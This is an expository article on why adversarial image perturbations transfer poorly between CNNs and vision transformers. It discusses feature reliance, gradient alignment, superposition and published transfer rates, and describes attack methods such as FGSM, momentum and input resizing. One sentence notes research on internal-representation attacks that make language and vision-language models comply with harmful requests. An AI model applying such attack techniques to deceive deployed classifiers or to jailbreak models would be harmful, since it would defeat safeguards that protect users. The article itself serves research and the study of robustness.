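# Why adversarial examples transfer poorly between architectures: feature reliance and the evidence from saliency maps

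## The transfer problem and the argument from features

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is slight, and people generally don't notice it. An example computed on one neural network sometimes also fools another, in which case researchers say that it *transfers*. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a system whose inner workings are secret. It is also a clue to what networks pick up from images, since an example that fools one network design often fails on another. A common explanation is that the two designs rely on different features of the image. Proponents of this explanation often point to saliency maps, which are pictures showing the estimated influence of each part of an input on the model's output.

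### One image, slightly changed

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After they added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static, GoogLeNet labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats these figures.

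The added pattern is called the perturbation. Its budget, written ε (epsilon), caps how far any single pixel value may move. In the panda picture, ε was 0.007, corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Experiments on transfer usually allow more. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set ε at 16/255, so each red, green or blue value may shift by up to 16 of its 255 steps, about sixteen times as much as in the panda picture.

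To choose the pattern, the attacker uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training works with a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, the input gradient, shows whether raising or lowering that pixel would make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

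x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each derivative. Stronger attacks take repeated, smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the total change to at most ε per pixel.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can affect a model's output. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε according to the sign of its weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. The budget ε is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and their small effects add up because they all shift the score in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly cancel out.

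### Trying the example on another network

The attacker computes the perturbation on the source model (or "surrogate") and then tries it on the target model (or "victim"). An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives the panda any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives it a label the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted transfer is therefore stricter, because the target model must make one particular mistake. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the one-step targeted attack, in which the attacker computes the gradient for the chosen label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

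Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer in a way that suits comparisons between architectures. They took m images that source model S and target model T both classify correctly, computed an adversarial version x′ of each on S, and counted the mistakes that T made:

transfer rate(S→T) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[T(x′ₖ) ≠ yₖ]

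The bracket equals 1 when T gets image k wrong and 0 otherwise. The count includes only images that both models get right before the attack, because otherwise ordinary errors would be counted as transfer. One of the networks in their experiments, a ResNet-50, misclassified, even without an attack, about a quarter of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

Other papers use a different denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) computes the rate only over examples that fooled the source model. Suppose both models classify 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools the source on 900 of them, and only 270 images, all among those 900, fool the target. Mahmood and colleagues' formula gives 27 per cent and the survey's gives 30. The gap widens as the attack on the source gets weaker,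 so comparing rates from different papers requires some care.

### Two ways of reading an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter responds to one small pattern, such as an edge or part of a stripe, wherever it occurs. In AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012, the first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, and later layers apply 5-by-5 and 3-by-3 windows to the output of earlier ones. The network therefore combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers, once each window covers a summary of a wider region. The ResNets that appear throughout the literature on transfer are CNNs.

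A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the image into square patches. A common patch size is 16 by 16 pixels, which divides a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes the lists through layers of self-attention (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026, *In Transformer We Trust?*). A self-attention layer updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, with weights computed from the patches' contents, so a patch in one corner can influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on.

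CNNs and ViTs may still end up using the same information, since they typically train on the same photographs with the same labels. A ViT can learn fine patterns inside a patch, and the deep layers of a CNN can register the outline of a whole animal. Each architecture makes some features easier to learn, but whether the two therefore learn different features is an empirical question.

### Features and reliance

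"Feature" is a loose word, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave it an exact meaning. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture looks. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, that is, if the average of y·f(x) over ordinary images is positive. A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can reverse that agreement within the budget. In symbols, with δ standing for any allowed perturbation:

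E[y · f(x)] > 0, but E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Such a feature helps a classifier label ordinary photographs correctly, so training only for accuracy does not stop the classifier from using it, even if no human could see it.

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted vote of features, which outputs the sign of b + Σ w_f · f(x), where b is a constant. In this model, reliance on a feature is the size of its weight w_f, or how much the output changes when f changes. Two networks could both compute a feature but rely on it differently, because one gives it a large weight and the other almost none. Real networks do not come with a labelled list of features and weights, which is why much of the evidence is indirect.

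### The argument in four premises

With these terms the explanation of poor transfer can take a definite form:

1. Architecture families rely on partly different features.
2. An attack mainly disturbs the features on which its source model relies.
3. The same perturbation therefore disturbs a target model less if that model relies on other features.
4. Saliency maps reveal the difference in reliance.

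The first three claims make up the explanation. The claim about saliency maps concerns the evidence, and it could be false even if the explanation is true, because the networks might rely on different features that the maps don't show.

Mondal and Jagtap give a recent version of this argument. They note that adversarial examples do not transfer easily between CNNs and ViTs, which they take to suggest that CNNs emphasise local textures while ViTs capture global relationships. This is a reasonable conjecture about the cause, but anyone who infers different features from poor transfer cannot then cite those features as independent support for the explanation. Premise 1 therefore needs evidence from outside the transfer experiments.

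One way to measure feature reliance is to remove a single kind of information from the images and see how much accuracy each network loses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original performance when texture was smoothed away, and 83 per cent when large blocks of the image were shuffled to destroy its overall shape. The study attributes older CNNs' heavy reliance on local shape to their training, since CNNs with better training regimes show less of it. This weakens a premise that ties feature reliance to architecture families. But *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that one filter may damage the image more than another. After putting the damage on a common scale, it finds that reliance on texture is stronger than reliance on shape.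 The familiar contrast between texture-reliant CNNs and shape-reliant ViTs is therefore a poor starting point, because researchers still disagree about which features CNNs rely on most.

Premise 2 concerns what a perturbation contains. If an attack works by disturbing predictive features, another network should be able to learn something from the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by labeling perturbed images with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for and training new networks on them. The new networks did well on unaltered test images, which they could hardly have done if the perturbations were meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. The premise therefore holds for some attacks and fails for others, so it needs the qualifier "mainly".

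We can test the step from different reliance to smaller disturbance by varying how much the source and target overlap in the features they rely on and checking whether transfer varies with it. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned more from a ResNet-50's relabelled images were also fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Premise 3 predicts this result, but five architectures are few, and an architecture that is generally sensitive to faint patterns might score high on both measures without having anything particular in common with the ResNet-50.

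For saliency maps to support the argument, they have to track what the networks actually use, and a CNN's map has to differ more from a ViT's than from another CNN's. Experiments on language models give reason for caution about the first condition. Mondal and Jagtap recount that researchers replaced the attention weights, which many people read as a saliency map, with very different ones and barely changed the output. Even an accurate map marks places in the image, whereas the argument is about features. The maps of two networks can both highlight the panda's head when one network uses the texture of the fur and the other uses the outline of the ears.

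### Why transfer succeeds at all

The first researchers to study adversarial examples were struck by how well the examples transferred. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of their examples also fooled networks with different numbers of layers, or networks trained on entirely separate data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that examples also transfer to other kinds of learning algorithm, such as decision trees, but notes that the transfer rate "is not perfect".

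Transfer was far from perfect even in 2013. On pictures of handwritten digits, the examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for one simple linear classifier fooled another 87.1 per cent of the time, but those made for a small neural network fooled one twice as wide only 6.6 per cent of the time. Transfer also depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. Between two networks with different layer sizes, the error rate rose from 26.2 to 98 per cent when they enlarged the perturbations from a typical size of about 0.06 to 0.1, whereas random noise of the larger size caused errors on under 3 per cent of images. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the perturbations were too small to change features that the models share.

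Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to similarity between models. They argued that networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and that a perturbation hurts any model whose loss rises along roughly the same direction. They also found that when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial example, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Ilyas and colleagues later restated the idea in terms of features, arguing that two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that manipulates those features will work on both. The argument about architectures infers from this that a lack of shared features should prevent transfer.

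That symmetry makes the account attractive, but it also means the account has to explain both successful and failed transfer. Mahmood and colleagues called transfer between ViTs and other networks "unexpectedly low", yet they also found low transfer between two large CNNs of the same type. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples from adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them, transfer better than others even across families. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates above 91 per cent from one model to another for ViTs.

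The transfer rate also depends on the choice of attack. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a plain repeated-step attack computed on a ResNet-50 fooled a ViT 7.5 per cent of the time, while another gradient-based attack with the same source, target and budget fooled it 46.3 per cent of the time. The two networks relied on the same features in both tests, so a difference in reliance cannot by itself determine the transfer rate. A defender of the feature account can reply that the plain attack changes whichever features affect the ResNet-50 fastest, including some that only the ResNet-50 uses, while the better attack changes more of the features that both networks use. This is plausible, but it means that the account must consider how much the networks' features overlap and which of the shared features a given attack changes.

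## Theory: how different features would stop a perturbation from transferring

The overlap between two networks' features affects transfer through their input gradients. An attack follows the source model's gradient, so its effect on the target model depends on how closely the two gradients align. For small perturbations, a short calculation makes this relationship precise and shows that feature overlap is only one of several factors that determine whether an attack succeeds.

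### The effect of a small step

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measured transfer by the target model's loss on the adversarial example rather than by counting mistakes. When a perturbation δ is small, that loss changes almost linearly:

L_T(x + δ) ≈ L_T(x) + δ · g_T

Here g_T is the target's input gradient at the image x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The attacker doesn't know g_T and uses the source's gradient g_S in its place. The algebra is simplest if the budget ε caps the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes) instead of the change in each pixel. The step that raises the source's loss fastest is then δ = ε · g_S/‖g_S‖, where the double bars stand for length. Putting this into the first formula gives

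rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models at x. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it is negative when a step that hurts the source helps the target. With full access to the target, an attacker could step along g_T itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g_T‖. Gradient alignment is therefore the fraction of the best possible effect that survives the transfer.

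The fast gradient sign method instead limits the change to each pixel, so a weighted comparison of the two gradients' signs replaces the cosine. Each pixel is weighted by the size of the target model's derivative there, and its weight is added where the signs match and subtracted where they differ. If the signs match on pixels that hold 60 per cent of the total weight, the attack keeps 60 − 40 = 20 per cent of its best possible effect.

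In Ilyas and colleagues' weighted vote of features, the gradient of a model's score is Σ w_f · ∇f(x). Each feature f contributes the direction of pixel changes that raises it fastest, scaled by the model's reliance on it, w_f. Suppose these directions all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. If two models each rely equally on four features and share two of them, their gradient alignment is 0.5. If they share none, the alignment is 0, and a small step along one model's gradient leaves the other's loss unchanged, so the perturbation does not transfer.

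In real networks, a measure of fur texture and a measure of ear outline may depend on some of the same pixels, in which case disturbing one disturbs the other. Two networks may also both detect fur but use filters that respond to different fine patterns. Gradient alignment is therefore at best a rough guide to how many features two networks share.

### Why weak alignment can be enough

A linear example shows what the formula implies for misclassification. The source and target classifiers each label an image by the sign of a score, and their weight vectors have length 1, so the score equals the signed distance from the decision boundary. The image is at distance 1 from both boundaries, on the correct side of each. A step of length s in the direction that lowers the source's score fastest takes that score to 1 − s and the target's score to 1 − s · cos θ.

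If the target's boundary lies at distance d, a step must be longer than d / cos θ to fool the target, where θ is the angle between the step and the shortest path to that boundary. For d = 1, a step of 1.2 that fools the source also fools the target only if the cosine exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At a cosine of 0.5, the step must be longer than 2. With a budget of 10, any cosine above 0.1 is enough. The attack fails at every budget only if the cosine is zero or negative.

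An attack that stops as soon as the source makes a mistake is therefore unlikely to transfer, since in this example it would need a cosine of nearly 1. Demontis and colleagues used attacks that use the whole budget to make the source as confident as possible in its mistake, and noted that these transfer better. The example also fits Szegedy and colleagues' early finding that larger perturbations transfer far better.

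A cosine of 0.1 would be a strong sign that two models have something in common, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value. The perturbation budget matters just as much, and transfer experiments often allow about sixteen times the change that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda image. If a target model were as easy to fool as GoogLeNet was on that image, and its loss kept rising linearly with the size of the perturbation, the attack would need only about a sixteenth of its best possible effect to succeed.

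Yet at this larger budget, the plain repeated-step attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark rarely transferred from a ResNet-50 to a ViT. The alignment may have been even lower than a sixteenth, the ViT's boundary may have been further away, or the straight-line approximation may have failed over so long a step. The transfer rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

According to Demontis and colleagues, the approximation holds for sufficiently small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model's loss curves little. For an attack with repeated steps to transfer, the two models' gradients have to stay aligned along the whole path, not just at the original image. After a few steps, the attack may be moving in a direction that raises the source's loss but not the target's. Demontis and colleagues therefore added the variability of the source's loss to their list of factors.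 This is how much retraining the source on a fresh sample of the same kind of data changes its loss at a given point. If the loss changes a lot, an attack may end at a local maximum that even another model of the same design lacks. They concluded that simpler models usually make better sources because their losses vary less.

Poor transfer can also come from the target alone. When Demontis and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, a stronger penalty on large weights shrank its input gradients and reduced its errors under attack. Such a target may resist a perturbation even from a closely aligned source, because its loss rises slowly in every direction. But Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model. Multiplying a classifier's score by ten makes its gradient ten times larger without changing any labels,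 so the gradient matters only relative to the change in score that would cause a mistake. Larger gradients in a CNN than in a ViT would not by themselves show that the CNN is easier to fool.

The angle between two models' gradients at an image is the same whichever model is the source of the attack. If adversarial examples made on a CNN fooled a ViT much more often than examples made on the ViT from the same images fooled the CNN, neither gradient alignment at those images nor the number of features the models share could explain the difference.

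### Features that share space

The simple case above gave every feature its own direction, but a network may not have enough room for that. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a list of 512 numbers.

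Superposition is the name for representing more features than there are dimensions. Some of the directions must then overlap, so activating one feature also registers faintly on others. This side effect is called interference. If v_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its activation, a readout of feature j gives

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over every other feature i

Most features are inactive on ordinary images, so the sum of their interference stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the target's readout, or 0.5 in total. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat this at every layer, because the false activations in one layer become the input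 to the next.

Gorton and Lewis tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, while training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They could not manipulate superposition directly in a full-size ResNet-18, but they found that images altered by a repeated-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images at the last stage they examined, as expected if attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. The counts depend on an approximate method for extracting features, and the correlation does not show that the extra active features cause the attack to succeed.

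Their explanation of transfer rests on an argument rather than an experiment. A network does best to overlap features that seldom occur together, because the interference then rarely matters. The data determine which features these are, so networks that learn from similar data should overlap the same features, and an attack that exploits those overlaps should work on all of them.

### Same evidence, different arrangement

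Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea directly on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into one block per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest total. A network has to compress the input into fewer numbers than there are classes and then compute a score for each class. Unlike with photographs, the experimenters can recompute the correct label after an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct label.

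In this linear network the best attack has an exact form. To push an input from class j towards class k, the attacker changes each piece of evidence in proportion to

v_i · (w_k − w_j)

where v_i is the direction in which the network stores that evidence and w_k and w_j are the directions from which it reads the two classes. A repeated-step attack, which knows nothing of this formula, found almost the same perturbations. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes squeezed into 2 dimensions and still 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, against about zero for random perturbations. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

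A small example in the paper's appendix shows why the arrangement matters. Two networks each store three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. Class 3 points halfway between them in network A, and halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2 in network B. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3 in network A, but lowers it sharply in network B. With components listed in class order, the two perturbations are proportional to (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, −1.41), and their cosine is 0.71. By the rule for linear classifiers, an attacker using network A's perturbation on network B would need a step about 1.4 times as long as with network B's own.

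To see how this affects transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each input became active together with a partner in another class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes were often active together. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks, checking whether the same classes overlapped in both and whether attacks on one fooled the other.

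| Training data | Similarity of arrangement (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired inputs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity score is the correlation between the two networks' tables of overlaps, so a score of 1 would mean that every pair of classes is related in the same way in both networks. Transfer rises steeply as the score increases, although the rates for paired inputs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

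The 5 per cent transfer rate is the biggest problem for the argument about architectures, because those networks had the same design, learned the same task, and used the same evidence for every class. They differed in their side effects, meaning how strongly evidence for one class happened to affect another class's score. Since the definition of reliance covers any change in output when a feature changes, these differences could be called "different feature reliance". In that sense, two networks can rely on different features even if they use the same evidence for each class. Inferring from the low transfer rate alone that one network used texture and the other shape would therefore be a mistake.

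### What superposition predicts for different architectures

If the data alone determined how features are arranged, a CNN and a ViT trained on the same photographs should end up with similar arrangements, and attacks should transfer well between them. Superposition would then make poor transfer between architecture families harder to explain.

Some evidence supports this. Stevinson and colleagues trained ViTs on several sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores, and found that networks from different random starts overlapped the same classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between their overlaps was 0.99 with the narrowest layer and 0.80 with the widest. Similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. A ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, had almost the same average overlap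 as the ViT at each width. But different architectures can have the same average overlap without overlapping the same classes, and the researchers did not test one architecture's adversarial examples on another.

The data don't always determine the arrangement, either. When Stevinson and colleagues adapted a ViT pretrained on millions of other images to CIFAR-10, it classified almost perfectly and spaced the classes about equally, in an order that varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the usual arrangement reflects which classes are hard for a network to tell apart. If so, two networks could differ in arrangement because they were trained differently or because the task was easier for one of them, regardless of their architectures.

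The superposition account also leaves out the layers between the pixels and the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their linear networks have identical best attacks if one is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, because rotation leaves every overlap unchanged. The proof requires the same rotation for the part that stores the evidence and the part that reads it. In an image classifier, many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the final scores, and these are where a CNN and a ViT differ most. Even if both networks placed "cat" next to "dog" in the last layer, different pixel changes might be needed to move a cat towards a dog. Superposition is therefore compatible with both good and poor transfer between families, and we can't use it to predict which to expect until someone specifies how architecture changes the route from pixels to features.

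### Same function, different internals

Differences between two networks' internal representations need not affect transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on the input, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on a model's internal representation, which is specific to that model. They consider a network that converts an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs the weighted sum w · φ(x). A second network uses the list Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and the weights Qᵀw. The changes cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, even though their internal lists may be very different.

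A perturbation of the input must then harm both networks equally. A perturbation δ of the internal list, however, changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that the transformation leaves the weights unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection and gave the attacker the most damaging internal perturbation of a fixed length. The share of the harm that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, the same kind of quantity as in the linear example. Its average is zero, and the perturbation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), or 3.5 per cent for a list of H = 512 numbers. The probability that it reaches a size t is at most 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For 512 numbers, the chance that at least a fifth of the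 effect carries over, whether helpful or harmful, is below one in ten thousand.

They also trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. For 20 images of one class, they looked for a single perturbation that would push all 20 into another chosen class. Perturbing the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on those used to find the perturbation, or slightly less well. When they perturbed an internal layer instead, the attack succeeded on the networks used to find it but mostly failed on the others, and allowing a larger perturbation did not help. The first layer they tried was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Gupta and colleagues report a similar contrast for attacks that make language models and vision-language models comply with harmful requests.

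The smallest budget in the image experiment was 0.25 per value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about four times the 16/255 common in transfer research. As the linear example shows, a large budget can let a perturbation transfer despite weak alignment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that internal attacks are fragile, but weaker evidence that attacks on pixels transfer at ordinary budgets.

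Attacks between CNNs and ViTs normally change pixels, so they are the kind that can transfer. But the proof covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. A CNN and a ViT that agree on nearly every ordinary photograph may still disagree on slightly altered ones, as the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues did when they learned from independent inputs. The argument about architectures therefore needs evidence that the two families' outputs respond differently to changes in the pixels, not only that the families represent images differently inside.

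## Transfer rates measured between architectures

The 2021 comparison by Mahmood and colleagues is an early source for the claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly between CNNs and ViTs. They tested ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained on a very large collection of photographs. The ViTs were pretrained in the same way but the ResNets were not, so the models differ in training as well as architecture.

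For each pair of networks, they chose 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three untargeted attacks on the source network, and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, a plain repeated-step attack, and a momentum attack, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones to keep the direction of the steps steadier. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 16/255 for ImageNet.

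Adversarial examples made on the CNN BiT-M-R50x1 fooled the large transformer ViT-L-16 in only 5.7 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, 15.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 11.8 per cent on ImageNet. Examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled the CNN in 42.5, 47.6 and 34.3 per cent of cases on the same datasets. These ImageNet figures are for a ViT-L-16 that takes images 512 pixels wide, while the table gives more ImageNet rates for the 224-pixel version.

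| Source | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | BiT-M-R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
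| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

Nearly nine in ten examples transferred between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, but fewer than half transferred between any ViT and any CNN. Weak attacks on the source network can't explain this gap, because the plain iterative and momentum attacks fooled every ImageNet network on all the test images when they used that network's own gradient.

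But the results don't divide strictly by architecture. BiT-M-R152x4 misclassified between 24 and 28 per cent of the examples whichever network they came from, and the smaller BiT-M-R50x1 was no better a source of transferable examples than a ViT. The BiT models and the ResNets are all CNNs, yet examples from BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ResNet-50 about as rarely as examples from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16, probably because of differences in training. Examples can also transfer poorly between two ViTs. Those from the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16 28.0 per cent of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4 per cent). Shrinking the image to fit a network with a smaller input may disrupt a finely tuned adversarial pattern.

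Another experiment by Mahmood and colleagues shows that a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well. They trained substitute networks on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, with labels supplied by the target, ViT-L-16, and used them to attack it. When the substitute was a ViT with large-scale pretraining, the target classified 53.0 per cent of the attacked images correctly. When the same ViT had no pretraining, the target classified 92.4 per cent correctly. That attack was weaker than the one from VGG-16, a CNN, which left the target's accuracy at 84.4 per cent. The ViT without pretraining had probably learned little from so few images, so this is not a fair comparison between architectures.

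### Stronger attacks from vision transformers

Each rate in the table is the best of three attacks, which sometimes differed widely. From ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50, the plain repeated-step attack transferred 21.0 per cent of the time and the one-step attack 44.0 per cent. From ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-16, the repeated-step attack did better, at 63.9 per cent against 59.2. The same pattern held with ResNet-50 as the source: repeated steps did slightly better than a single step against ResNet-152 but much worse against ViT-B-16 (7.3 per cent instead of 22.2). Further steps along the source's gradient seem to exploit details that the source shares with closely related networks but not with distant ones. The feature account predicts this, but gradients that diverge along the path for some other reason would also produce it.

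In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial examples from ViTs transferred poorly because the ViTs' features were weak or because the attacks were. The ViTs they used update a summary of the image, called the class token, at every layer, but predict the label only from its final version. Ordinary attacks target that final prediction. Naseer and colleagues applied the classifier to the class token after every layer and attacked all the resulting predictions together. In a second version, they also trained small add-on modules, leaving the ViT itself unchanged, to make the predictions from early layers more accurate.

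The 5,000 adversarial images were made on DeiT-B, a ViT with 86 million parameters, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The averages below are over the four CNNs and five transformers used as classification targets.

| Attack on DeiT-B | Average on CNNs | Average on transformers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated steps | 25.6% | 45.7% | 20.1 |
| With momentum | 45.4% | 65.4% | 19.9 |
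| With momentum and random resizing | 60.1% | 69.1% | 9.0 |
| The same, on every stage's reading | 78.8% | 87.5% | 8.6 |
| The same, with the trained modules | 85.2% | 88.8% | 3.6 |

In random resizing, the attacker shrinks or pads the image slightly at random before computing each gradient, which keeps the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions. This alone cut the gap between the families by more than half. Both rates were still between 60 and 70 per cent, so the gap did not shrink simply because they were approaching 100. With the strongest attack, the transformer ViT-L was a harder target than the CNN ResNet-152 (78.9 against 84.9 per cent).

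Naseer and colleagues concluded that the low transfer from ViTs was due only to poor attacks. The table supports most of this claim. The first four rows use the same networks, so the twenty-point gap in the first row can't be a fixed consequence of their features. However, the better attacks may concentrate on the features that DeiT-B and the CNNs share.

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that combined three techniques. The attack treated the source ViT's self-attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so that the perturbation would not be tailored to how that ViT sets them. It also changed only a random selection of patches at each step and favoured perturbations that were larger overall, within the same limit per pixel. Averaged over four source ViTs, the combined attack raised the transfer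 rate to CNNs from 14.2 per cent, for a plain repeated-step attack, to 42.6 per cent.

From this they inferred that the two families' feature extractors and built-in biases "are not as different as one might suspect". The transfer evidence is usually read the opposite way, and their own numbers only partly support their inference. Transfer to other ViTs also rose, from 26.2 to 58.7 per cent. The CNN rate went from just over half of the ViT rate to nearly three-quarters of it, but the gap between them grew from 12 to 16 percentage points.

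One of the older attacks tested, which blurs the gradient before each step, performed almost equally on both architectures, averaging 20.9 per cent on ViTs and 20.8 per cent on ordinary CNNs. Compared with the plain attack, it was weaker on ViTs and stronger on CNNs, so blurring may have removed something that only the ViTs were sensitive to.

A perturbation can also fool both families if the attacker has access to both. Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of a ViT and a BiT model, weighting the ViT's gradients by its attention map. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 classified 27.3 per cent of the resulting images correctly, and BiT-M-R101x3 classified 24.7 per cent correctly. The perturbation budget is therefore large enough to fool both networks at once, but the perturbation may be two separate patterns added together rather than one that disturbs a shared feature.

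### From CNNs to vision transformers

The improvements above are for examples made on ViTs. Naseer and colleagues also made examples on two CNNs, and for these, random resizing helped much less against a large transformer. With VGG-19 as the source, it raised the rate on ViT-L from 12.8 to 16.9 per cent and the rate on ResNet-152 from 47.0 to 62.1 per cent. Smaller transformers were easier to fool, so a rate measured on one ViT does not reliably predict the rate on others. Without random resizing, the same VGG-19 examples fooled T2T-7, a small transformer, 47.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they fooled ResNet-152.

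Newer attacks have narrowed the gap in transfer from CNNs to ViTs but have not closed it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks at a perturbation budget of 16/255, including its own, which searches for perturbations around which the source model's loss stays high and changes little. Examples made on the CNN Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 between 20.4 and 56.7 per cent of the time, depending on the attack. On six other ordinary CNNs, the rates ranged from 56.3 to 95.4 per cent. The ViT's rate was 43 percentage points below the average for those CNNs with the attack that fooled the ViT least often, and 35 points below with the attack that fooled it most often.

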